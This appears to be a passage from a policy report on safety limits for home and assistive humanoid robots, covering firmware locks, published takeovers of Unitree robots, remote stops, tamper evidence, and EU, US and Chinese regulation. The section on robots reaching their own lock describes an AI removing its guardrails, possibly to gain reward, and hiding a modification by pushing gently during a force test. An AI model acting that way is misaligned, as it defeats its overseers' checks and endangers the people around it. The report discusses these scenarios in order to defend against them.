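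A robot that accepts only signed software can still exceed its limits. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot also needs a counter that only goes up and must reject any version numbered below it. An intruder who takes over the software while it is running can override a limit until the next restart. Signed software also depends on accurate sensors. If a damaged or altered joint sensor reports half the true torque, a force monitor set to 140 N will let the arm push with 280 N.

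### One body at several prices

Some owners can remove a limit by paying more. The Chinese maker Unitree sells most of its robots in several editions, and the most expensive, EDU, allows customers to write their own control software ("secondary development").

| Unitree robot | Cheapest edition | EDU edition |
|---|---|---|
| R1, humanoid | 20 joints, arm load about 2 kg | 26 to 40 joints, arm load about 2 kg |
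| G1, humanoid | Knee torque 90 Nm, arm load about 2 kg | Knee torque 120 Nm, arm load about 3 kg |
| Go2, four-legged | Up to 2.5 m/s | Up to 5 m/s |
| As2, four-legged | Torque 45 Nm, carries 45 kg standing | Torque about 90 Nm, carries 65 kg standing |

Much of the price difference between R1 models pays for hardware. On Unitree's product page, the $5,900 R1 has six more joints than the $4,900 R1 AIR and a second camera lens. The EDU has the same size, weight and arm load as the standard R1, so an EDU buyer mainly gains permission to program the robot, along with optional hands and computers.

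The source of the other robots' extra strength is less clear. The cheaper editions may have weaker motors, or the same motors with a software cap. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) gives both editions the same height and leg length but does not explain the difference in knee torque. RoboStore, a reseller, says the EDU versions have the same frame as the basic one, and lists some of them at 90 Nm, which contradicts the brochure. heise online's *Unitree's As2 Robot Dog* says that Unitree generally gives no information about its motors.

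The difference matters to anyone who buys a weaker edition because it seems safer. If all As2 robots had the same motors, removing the cap from the cheapest one would double its torque. Buyers should therefore assess a robot by what its body could do without the software limits.

Price locks can also weaken safety limits. An owner who could get a $1,000 upgrade for free has good reason to look for a way past the lock, and if the same mechanism enforces the speed limit near people, bypassing it may remove that limit too. Makers should use separate mechanisms for the two. Unitree only asks customers to refrain from "any dangerous modifications".

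Developer access is useful, however. Ames's laboratory could test its safety filter on a G1 only because it could change the robot's commands. A maker could give researchers control of the joints but keep a speed cap in the safety controller and require special permission to raise it. The maker could tie this permission to a named customer, because otherwise a university might sell an unrestricted robot second-hand to a family.

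### What security researchers have found

Researchers have twice shown that an outsider could take complete control of a Unitree humanoid.

| Disclosed | Models confirmed | Access gained | What Unitree did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Four: the G1 and H1 humanoids, and two four-legged robots | Complete control, wirelessly, from nearby | Stopped answering the researchers in July, then said in late September that it had completed most fixes |
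| August 2026 | One: the G1 EDU | Complete control, wirelessly, from nearby | Fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service and paid a $5,000 reward; nobody had confirmed a fix for the robot's own software |

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) says the first attack was, to the magazine's knowledge, the earliest major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The researchers said that one infected robot could infect others nearby. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that the second attack could spread the same way, although Olivier Laflamme, who discovered it, had tested this on only two robots in one room. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) says nobody has confirmed whether the later flaws affect other models.

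Laflamme says an intruder could disable the G1's collision detection and other safety checks. Only the physical limits of the robot's body would remain, and a robot of about 40 kg can do considerable harm within them. Laflamme found the flaws in about three months, which is not long if the method then works on every robot of that model.

Encryption alone did not prevent any of this. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a study based on taking a G1 apart, found both a sophisticated two-layer encryption system and critical vulnerabilities.

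Other makers' robots are not necessarily more secure than Unitree's. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Few outsiders have had a NEO or a Digit 5 to take apart. Academic work on humanoid security is also limited. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety and give less attention to cybersecurity.

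### Keeping the safety controller off the network

A separate safety controller can keep a speed limit in force after an intruder takes over the main computer, as long as that computer cannot raise the limit. A maker could require a technician to open a panel, turn a key and plug in a cable before anyone can raise it. The main computer could still lower the limit, for example when a child comes into the room.

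Remote stop buttons need a wireless link, which intruders could exploit. If the link can carry only a stop message, the worst an intruder can do with it is stop the robot. That is much less dangerous than making its arm move fast, but it is still serious if the robot is helping someone out of the bath.

This separation gets harder to maintain as safety functions become more complex. A speed cap is a single number that may never need to change, but software that detects people will need regular corrections. A sensible compromise is to let the maker update the detection software remotely but keep the speed cap in the isolated controller. If an update breaks the detection software, the robot may not slow down for someone, but it still cannot exceed the cap.

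### Updates that change a limit

The maker can usually remove a limit more easily than anyone else. Suppose an over-the-air update raises a home robot's hand speed near people from 1.06 to 1.5 m/s. For the 3 kg arm in the earlier example, the peak force of a blow to the chest rises from 280 to about 396 N, and the energy doubles. The robot looks the same after the update, so a resident who has learned how close it is safe to stand has no reason to step back.

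Unitree advertises continuous over-the-air upgrades for every edition of the R1. According to the brochure for its Go2 robot dog, the robot updates itself with the user's authorisation. That authorisation means little if the update notice mentions only "improved performance". A useful notice would give the old and new limits in figures, and in a care home it should also reach the people who work beside the robot.

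Updates can also remove abilities. According to developers' notes titled *Unitree G1*, one firmware version apparently stopped some G1 robots from using one walking mode and left them with another that was broken. This is an annoyance in a laboratory, but if an update stopped a feeding robot from lifting a fork, its user could miss a meal.

Releasing an update to a few robots first reduces the number of people at risk, but it may not reveal a rare fault. Suppose an update causes one injury per 10,000 hours of operation. In a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work four hours a day, it would injure about four people on the first day. A week's trial on 100 robots would total only 2,800 hours, so there is a 76% chance that nobody would be hurt and the maker would miss the fault.

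Treating changes to limits differently from other changes would be safer. The maker could send security fixes at any time but would need someone on site to approve a higher speed or a wider task scope, after any reassessment the law requires. The maker could lower a limit immediately in an emergency and otherwise give notice first, so that people who depend on the robot can arrange other help.

### Musk's stop that no update could change

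Elon Musk proposed a more permanent safeguard for Tesla's Optimus in an April 2022 TED interview. Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* quotes him as wanting the robot to carry a local ROM chip that "cannot be updated over the air". ROM is read-only memory, whose contents are fixed when the chip leaves the factory. If anyone said "stop stop stop", the robot would stop.

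Tesla does not appear to have announced building such a chip. A reader commenting on an essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus recalled Musk making a similar promise at a Tesla event later in 2022, but this is weak evidence that he made it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk told investors in October that the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability still needed work. Parts of the design are still changing, so Tesla could add the chip before it delivers robots to outside customers.

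With this design, neither a bad update nor a remote intruder could rewrite the stop. But the chip would need its own microphone and its own connection to the motors. If the sound reached it through the main computer, an intruder could block the sound.

Tesla could not correct faults in a permanent speech recogniser without replacing the chip. If the recogniser missed one "stop" in ten and needed to hear only one of three, it would miss all three once in a thousand times, assuming the misses were independent. But it might miss every "stop" from someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke. A character on television might also stop the robot by accident.

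Balance is a harder problem because a standing humanoid falls over if the chip cuts the power. If the chip instead signals the balance controller to lower the robot gently, the stop depends on software that Tesla can update and an intruder might alter. The chip could trigger a controlled stop first and then cut the power if the robot is still moving a few seconds later, but someone in the way could be hurt in those seconds.

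According to Quartz, Musk also said in the interview that Optimus would be slow enough to run away from and that a person could "most likely overpower it". Neither limit would help someone who cannot get out of bed, so for assistive robots, a physical button within reach would be a better supplement to the voice command.

A maker could apply the same idea to other limits, for example by storing a maximum speed in read-only memory and letting ordinary software choose any lower value. The maximum would have to be right from the start. If researchers later found it too high for frail people, the maker could lower the working limit through a software update, but that lower limit would be only as secure as the software.

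### Switching a robot off from far away

After a serious accident, a maker may want to stop every robot of the same model. Alt and colleagues point out that this may require visits to warehouses, hospitals and homes. Fifty technicians each visiting six homes a day would need over a month to reach 10,000 robots.

The maker can send each robot a signed permit to operate that expires after, say, seven days, renew it regularly, and disable the robot by not renewing it. *How to not build AGI* proposes a similar scheme for AI chips. A remote stop command is faster, but it does not reach a robot that is offline, while an expiring permit stops the robot even if someone disconnects it. However, a dangerous robot could keep running for up to a week, and a safe one would stop if its owner's internet connection failed for eight days, or if the maker went bankrupt and nobody took over the renewals.

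Any permanent link also creates security and privacy risks, as Alt and colleagues warn. In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree says hackers had obtained the management key to a third-party remote-access service that its Go1 robot dog used. If one key could stop a whole fleet of assistive robots, whoever stole it could leave thousands of people without help at once. A maker can reduce this danger by requiring several people with separate keys to approve a fleet-wide stop.

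The robot should also not simply freeze when its permit expires, and a permit that lapses over an unpaid subscription should never leave someone stranded. An assistive robot could finish lowering the person it is holding, call a carer, and then continue with a few low-risk functions, such as fetching a phone at low speed. The maker should be able to disable these remaining functions only if they are themselves dangerous, and should have a plan for getting help to users.

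### Repairs, tamper evidence and research

A limit that only the maker can change may also make the robot impossible for anyone else to repair. Unitree's warranty on the R1 lasts 6 to 12 months, depending on the edition, so an owner will probably have to pay for most repairs. If every replacement motor needs the maker's electronic approval, a disabled user may wait weeks for a repair that a local workshop could do in an hour.

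Some control over parts is reasonable, because a stronger motor or a wrongly calibrated torque sensor can raise the forces that the robot exerts. A new battery cover or fingertip cannot, so makers could restrict only the parts that affect a limit. They could still let any competent repairer fit those parts, provided the robot then passes a test with a force gauge. The robot could run at its lowest speed until it passes.

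Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened the robot but does not prevent them from opening it. The simplest kind is a seal that breaks when the panel opens. A switch under the panel can also record each opening in a log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone who wants to delete an entry unnoticed must rewrite all the later ones. Regularly sending the latest hash to an outside computer would expose this rewriting too. A more aggressive design erases the robot's cryptographic keys when the panel opens, but this would also disable the robot after an honest repair.

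Security researchers also need access. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of affected Unitree robots to use isolated networks and turn off Bluetooth, and told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." If makers lock out independent researchers, criminals may be the first to find the flaws. Unitree took a better approach with Laflamme, verifying the findings, paying for them and fixing part of the problem before publication.

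### When the robot can reach its own lock

All these locks rely on being hard to remove without skilled hands. Alt and colleagues argue that an advanced robot may be able to modify its own body and remove its guardrails, which would make its safety mechanisms much harder to secure. A robot that can assemble machinery can also unscrew a panel and bypass a safety controller. If it cannot reach its own back, another robot can do it. As robots become more dexterous, a lock that stops today's robot may not stop its successor.

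A robot dexterous enough to modify itself will do so only if its AI attempts it. Alt and colleagues suggest that a system that has learned to maximise a reward could alter its hardware to get more of it, though they present this as an intuition about future systems. Robots now on sale still have trouble with household chores, so self-modification is unlikely to cause accidents in the next year or so.

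A more immediate route is that an owner who lacks the skill to bypass a speed limit might ask the robot to do it, or ask one robot to work on another. Makers could forbid robots to open themselves or each other, but this would be a rule in the AI model, with all the weaknesses of such rules. It would also prevent robots from repairing each other, a useful ability in a large warehouse.

A maker can protect a limit better by embedding the safety circuit in hard resin inside the motor housing, so that anyone who digs it out destroys the motor. Limits built into the robot's body are the hardest to remove. A robot can remove a software cap without any new parts, but if its motors are weak, it has to obtain stronger ones and fit them. This is a good reason to give home robots no more power than their jobs need, instead of fitting powerful motors and restricting them with software.

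Outside systems can run checks that the robot cannot easily tamper with. In remote attestation, an outside computer sends the robot a random number. A secure chip in the robot signs this number together with a hash of the software loaded at startup, and the outside computer compares the hash with an approved list. The number is new each time, so the robot cannot reuse an old answer. A charging dock could require a valid answer before supplying power, so a robot with altered software and a four-hour battery would soon run out of power unless it could charge elsewhere.

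Attestation covers software, so it would miss a bypassed wire or a new motor. A dock could also have the robot push against a force plate, which would reveal an accidental fault such as a badly calibrated sensor. But a robot hiding a modification could push gently during the test. Other robots could inspect the robot with their cameras, though if they run the same model, they may share whatever flaw led to the modification.

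Physical inspection would therefore still be useful. An inspector with a screwdriver and a force gauge could check the seals, compare part numbers and measure the motors with the robot's own computer switched off. A care home could include this in its regular equipment checks. For someone living alone, the maker or an independent service would have to send an inspector and lend a replacement if the robot failed the inspection.

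## Laws and standards that require limits

Product-safety law rarely sets a numerical limit on how hard a robot may push. It requires the maker to state what the robot is for, assess how it could hurt someone, and build in the limits that the assessment shows to be necessary. The fullest example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

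### From an intended use to a built-in limit

The maker starts with the robot's intended use, as described in the instructions, and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, if the instructions for a care-home robot describe carrying cups of tea to a bedside table, a resident will eventually ask it to hold the cup to her lips, so the maker has to assess that use too.

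The maker then lists the hazards, such as scalding, and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. It has to reduce these risks in a fixed order, starting with design, such as a drinks machine that never serves tea above 55 °C. If a risk remains, the maker adds protective measures, such as a temperature sensor that makes the robot refuse a hot cup. Warnings come last and may cover only the risks that still remain. 1X's advice not to leave NEO alone with children or pets is a warning, so to sell NEO under these rules, 1X would have to show that it had first reduced the risk as far as it could through design and protective measures.

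Finally, the maker compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Makers usually show conformity by following a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that meets such a standard is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements the standard covers. Numerical limits usually come from these standards, because the Regulation itself gives no figure in newtons for a robot's arm. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision citing standards under the Regulation, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Experts Group (2026).

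### Why "any task" is hard to assess

The Regulation defines machinery as linked parts joined "for a specific application". 1X advertises hands that can do virtually any task a human can. If that claim is taken literally, the intended use is everything people do at home, and 1X would have to assess every way people could get hurt there. The 20-skill robot described earlier has 60,000 possible single steps. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need 1,000 hours to assess them, and at the same rate would need more than 6,800 years to assess the possible pairs of steps.

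A maker could write narrower instructions. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* lists about a dozen tasks, including fetching drinks, picking things up from the floor, and helping someone out of bed or into a bath, and a company could assess that many. But narrow instructions do not help much if the advertising suggests broader uses. If a promotional video shows the robot pouring from a kettle, owners will predictably ask it to do that, whatever the manual says.

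Assessing hazards is more promising than assessing tasks. A 55 °C limit covers tea, soup and gravy, and a speed limit near people applies to every chore. Built-in limits therefore make a general-purpose robot easier to assess as well as safer, and a maker that wants to sell such a robot in Europe will probably need several of them. Limits on temperature and speed would not stop a robot from giving someone the wrong pills, so the maker would still have to assess medicines as a separate task or exclude them.

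The Regulation also allows a machine to fall short of a requirement that the state of the art makes impossible to meet, provided it comes as close as possible. A maker might argue that nobody can yet build a robot that reliably recognises dangerous requests, but an inspector could reply that the robot should then accept fewer requests. The inspector seems to have the better argument, because the Regulation puts removing a hazard ahead of managing it, but no court has ruled on the point.

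### The Machinery Regulation's requirements for robots

Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, identifies robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" among the Regulation's main novelties. Control systems that have such behaviour and are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must not cause a machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This limit on task scope is binding, but the maker defines the task and movement space, and the Regulation does not say how narrow the definition must be. A definition as broad as "household chores, anywhere in the home" might pass.

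Another clause comes close to explicitly requiring built-in limits. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

The European Union requires a self-evolving machine to remain correctable at all times, but does not cap how much a robot may decide for itself. The machine's maker must enable it to record its safety software's decisions and keep them for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators what it is about to do and why. Makers should minimise the strain of any monitoring that needs long concentration. This counts against a design that has a carer watch all day for one error in a hundred movements.

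Some clauses fit humanoids badly. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over in use, and if its shape does not make it stable, the maker must provide "appropriate means of anchorage". A robot cannot walk if it is anchored to the floor. The rule on emergency stops is easier to apply to humanoids. A stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and may trigger protective movements, so a robot could kneel before its power goes off. ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for balancing robots, should eventually give makers a more suitable way to deal with stability in factories.

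Under the Regulation, a machine must also not drop anything it is holding if its network connection fails. A remotely operated robot carrying a cup of tea therefore needs a way to put it down without the operator's help.

The requirements for protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate tampering, are new and fairly strict. The maker must identify and protect the software and data that safety depends on. The robot must show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. Researchers have published two wireless takeovers of Unitree's G1, so a maker could hardly call such attacks unforeseeable.

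### When an outsider has to check

Makers of most machines assess conformity themselves, but six categories of product require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Two of these categories concern systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. One covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems inside a machine. When the system is inside a robot, the notified body has to examine only that system, not the rest of the robot.

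Humanoids as such are not on the list, so a company could sell a 129 kg walking robot in the EU on its own declaration, provided that conventional electronics performed the safety functions. It is unclear whether the learned software that Digit 5 uses to detect people needs an outside assessment, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning in a customer's building clearly qualifies. A network that the maker trains and freezes before sale is harder to classify, and most robots will probably use this kind.

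Ready-made person detectors and safety controllers are on another list. Their makers may assess these products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Oddly, this arrangement may require independent assessment of a learned person detector, which makes the robot safer. It does not require the same for the foundation model that determines whether the robot hands someone a knife, unless the maker relies on that model for a safety function. A maker could avoid the assessment by leaving the detector out, but would then have to show that the robot was safe without one.

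The German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has certified at least one humanoid under the older rules. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that AiMOGA Robotics, a unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery, obtained EU certificates for its robot Mornine covering machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity. A buyer would still need to know what use AiMOGA declared, because certification for greeting customers does not establish that a robot can safely help someone out of a bath.

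### Owners and makers who change a limit

A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change made after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require either new protective devices that involve altering the machine's safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Anyone who makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment.

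Under European Union law, a care home becomes the manufacturer of its robot if its technician raises the robot's hand speed near people from 1.06 to 1.5 m/s and the robot then needs another sensor wired into its safety controller. A private owner who makes the same change does not, because the law exempts a non-professional user who modifies their own machine "for his or her own use". It is unclear whether this exemption covers a daughter who modifies a robot that looks after her mother.

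An update that the maker planned does not count as a substantial modification. Instead, the original risk assessment must cover hazards from any evolution of the robot's behaviour that the maker intended and could foresee at the time of sale. This is hard for a company that promises new abilities with every update but does not yet know what they will be. Official guidance may help, but the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" on substantial modification. The compliance company IBF Solutions says the full guide is expected in the last quarter of 2026.

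### Is a home humanoid a household appliance?

These requirements may apply to a humanoid in a warehouse but not to one in a home. The Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" if they fall under the EU's separate laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. NEO does housework and has Wi-Fi, so 1X could claim the exclusion. NEO would still have to be safe under the radio equipment rules, but those have no similar limit to a "defined task and movement space".

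The exclusion suits washing machines and vacuum cleaners much better than a machine that walks around and can lift 70 kg, and a robot that its maker also sells to care homes is not purely domestic. Still, the text does not mention humanoids, and the Commission should settle whether the exclusion covers them before many reach European homes. Otherwise an old person in a care home could have stronger legal protection than one living alone with the same robot.

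### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI can be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act, such as recognising emotions, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs outside assessment. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

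It also changed how the Act applies to robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational-risk body, says the amendments took effect on 27 July. The AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover areas including risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that much depends on what the Commission writes.

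For about a year and a half, robots sold in the EU as machinery will be subject to the Regulation's general clauses on AI but not to the detailed requirements. Makers plan to deliver the first sizeable batches of humanoids during that period.

The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for convenience or automation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that folds towels could still count, because it controls an arm that can hit someone. Even then, it would be high-risk only if the robot needed an outside assessment for safety reasons, which depends on the Machinery Regulation's short list. A household robot not covered by the Machinery Regulation because it is an appliance would probably not be subject to these duties either, because the European Union specified that an assessment required only for matters such as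 radio interference does not make a product high-risk.

### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots in the home. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), concentrates on mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. BSI explains that makers had little experience of service robots in real use at the time, so the first edition did not adequately cover the hazards specific to each type.

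The second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers commercial as well as personal service robots. It considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots and adds material on safety-rated functions, but it is not meant for industrial or medical uses. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and the draft was still at that stage (50.00) in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the edition has probably just been published or soon will be.

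Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety at home depends on the person as well as the robot, because the robot changes what the person does, and this changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, a woman with a walking frame might step back to let a robot pass, and the robot might interpret this as a signal to come further forward. It could stay within every contact limit and still make her fall. Lee says ISO 13482 recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding pass marks, tests or enforcement for hazards that arise from this interaction.

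A companion document from ISO describes safety tests for the robots covered by ISO 13482. The magazine's introduction, which says that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods, is therefore too sweeping as a description of the standard and its supporting documents. However, the companion document lets the maker choose the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, and decide that different ones are acceptable, so two companies could test similar robots quite differently and both follow it. ISO cannot enforce any of its standards because it has no power to punish anyone, so enforcement has to come from a law such as the Machinery Regulation.

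Lee is more persuasive when asking, "Whose gait sets the baseline?" According to the earlier calculations, the same robot needs more than three times as much room to stop for a running child as for someone with a walking frame, so anyone writing a fixed distance into a standard has to choose which person to base it on. The industrial contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are similarly based on healthy adults. Lee adds that older people, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard.

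IEEE Spectrum also asked why engineers cannot define the robot's operating conditions more tightly. Lee replied that children, visitors, pets and clutter are the normal conditions of a home, and that a robot safe only around healthy adults in standardised rooms is not really a domestic humanoid. This seems to conflict with the Machinery Regulation, which requires a defined task and movement space, but a maker can restrict the robot's tasks without restricting the people around it. A robot that only fetches and carries, for example, can still be designed for anyone who enters the home. On Lee's argument, though, a maker cannot meet its legal duty by declaring that no frail person or child will be present.

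### China's standards system

In early 2026 a technical committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a physical body. Its six parts cover basic terms, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The document is a plan for the standards China intends to have, and does not itself cap a robot's force, speed or payload. Any numerical limits would have to come from the individual standards.

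Whether those figures are binding will depend on their legal status. Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with the prefix GB/T are recommended. A recommended standard can still have a large effect if public buyers require it. Chinese companies make a large share of the world's humanoids, and few manufacturers would want to build two versions of the same arm, so a mandatory Chinese limit on contact force would probably also affect robots sold elsewhere.

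### Federal rules in the United States

NEO's first customers are in the United States, which has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. No federal agency has to approve a home humanoid's safety before sale, and no mandatory federal standard limits its force or speed.

The most relevant law is the Consumer Product Safety Act. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, generally within 24 hours. The Commission can then seek a recall. The Act gives 1X a good reason to limit NEO's speed but leaves the choice of limit to the company. The Commission usually acts only once there is evidence of a problem. After an injury, the owner can also sue, mostly under state law.

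The Federal Communications Commission regulates the robot's radios but not its strength. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplaces. A home-care agency that sends an employee into a house with a robot has a general duty to protect that employee from serious recognised hazards, but the duty does not extend to the resident. Voluntary standards fill some of the gap. One of them is UL 3300, which Intertek presents as a North American requirement for service robots. A retailer or insurer may insist on such a standard even though federal law does not.

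### When an assistive robot is a medical device

Different rules apply if the robot is a medical device. In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at the maker's claims, including its advertising, to determine that intent. A robot sold to fetch slippers is a consumer product, but the same robot sold to feed people with quadriplegia is probably a medical device, in which case the Consumer Product Safety Act would not cover it.

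The FDA's requirements depend on a device's risk. Simple aids for eating, dressing or moving from bed to chair are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and most need no review before sale. Powered patient lifts and walking exoskeletons are in Class II, where additional controls apply. A humanoid that fed someone, dressed them and lifted them out of bed would not clearly fit any of these categories, so its maker would need to discuss with the FDA what evidence to provide.

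The EU's definition is more explicit about disability. It includes products that a maker specifically intends to alleviate or compensate for an injury or disability, which describes many assistive robots. The July amendments left medical devices under the AI Act's own high-risk rules, so an AI-controlled feeding arm that needs outside assessment will have to meet them directly from August 2028. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A maker that regularly retrains its robot's AI could lose this exception with a single large update.

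These definitions give makers a reason to be vague about whom a robot is for. A maker takes on medical-device duties if it says its robot is for people who cannot feed themselves, but may avoid them if it sells the robot as a "home assistant" and does not mention disability. Disabled people will still be among the keenest buyers, and they could end up with a robot whose limits suit healthy adults. European machinery law partly addresses this by requiring makers to consider predictable uses as well as advertised ones, but it does not help people whose robots count as household appliances.

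### What each instrument limits

| Instrument | Force and speed | Tasks | Autonomy | Binding? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Maker sets limits from its risk assessment; no figures for robot arms | Self-evolving robots must stay within a task space the maker defines | No cap, but self-evolving robots must remain correctable | Yes; home humanoids uncertain | 20 January 2027 |
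| EU AI Act, for robots that are machinery | No | No | Human oversight of high-risk AI, through additions to the Machinery Regulation | Yes, once the Commission adopts them | By 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI in medical devices | No | No | Human oversight | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 13482, first edition | Maker sets limits from its risk assessment | Concentrates on three types of robot | Treats wrong decisions as a hazard; no cap | No | 2014 |
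| ISO 13482, second edition | Considers physical contact | No fixed list | No cap | No | Awaiting final approval in June 2026 |
| ISO/TS 15066, now in ISO 10218 | Figures for each body region | No | No | No; industrial robots only | 2016; merged in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Stability of balancing robots | No | No | No; industrial robots only | Around mid-2028 |
| China's humanoid standards system | No figures | No | No | No; a plan for later standards | 2026 |
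| US Consumer Product Safety Act | No figures; recalls of hazardous products | No | No | Yes | In force |
| US medical-device law | Depends on the device's class | Depends on the intended use | Depends on the device's class | Yes, for medical devices | In force |

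## Proposals to restrict assistive and general-purpose robots further

Existing law mostly lets makers decide how strong, fast and independent their robots are. Several governments, researchers and companies have proposed limiting that choice. Most of the proposals concern how a robot treats the person it cares for, what it may carry, or which abilities a single machine may combine. Few set numerical limits on force or speed.

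### Companionship and intimate contact

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced on 2 December 2026 that it plans to write a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoids. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) summarises the main requirements. A humanoid would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on. Its user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand and could turn off its emotional functions with one touch. The robot would not be allowed to encourage the user to become emotionally dependent on it. It would have to carry an identification code that nobody can alter and protect privacy automatically in intimate settings.

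The public can comment on the plan from 3 to 9 December, and the drafters still have to settle the definitions and tests. Chinese law forbids companies from making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory standard, so this standard would have far more force than an ethical code.

Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. UBTech has a particular interest in how the ministry defines the "excessive" companionship it wants to restrict. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), by early July the company had taken more than 13,000 advance orders for its lifelike U1 robots, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. UBTech sells the U1 for "emotional companionship" and says the robots are "not boyfriends,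 girlfriends or partners".

The consent rule will be hardest to apply in care. A robot that washes someone touches them dozens of times in a few minutes, so it cannot reasonably ask before each touch. One confirmation for the whole wash, with a way to stop at any moment, would protect the person about as well. The standard will also need to specify who may consent for someone with advanced dementia. A similar question arises if a daughter can use the off switch to change how a robot talks to her mother.

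Inspectors could test some of the rules on dependence, for example by repeatedly trying to end a conversation and recording whether the robot pleads, sulks or changes the subject. It is harder to decide whether an hour of chat a day is too much for a widower who has no other company.

Two days before the industry ministry's announcement, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued broader guidelines for research and development. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes them as covering intelligent robots of any shape. Under the guidelines, developers should provide a way for people to take over or stop a robot, and should prevent "over-reliance" among children, old people and disabled people. The term "over-reliance" should be used carefully, because a man who cannot use his arms will rely on a feeding robot at every meal,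 and this may suit him better than relying on whoever is on shift.

The industry ministry plans eight other mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety. If that standard contains figures for contact force or speed, it could do more than the ethics standard to prevent injuries.

### Earlier proposals from care ethics and the European Parliament

Philosophers raised most of these concerns long before anyone sold a home humanoid. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that it is unethical to replace real social contact with a robot's imitation of it. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), listed further risks to old people, including deception and loss of privacy and liberty. But they also thought robots introduced with careful guidelines could make old people less dependent on others and give them more chances to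 socialise.

To address the worry about deception, a group of British researchers proposed in 2010 that makers should not use deceptive designs to exploit vulnerable users, and that it should be clear that a robot is a machine. China's identification requirement would make a similar rule legally binding.

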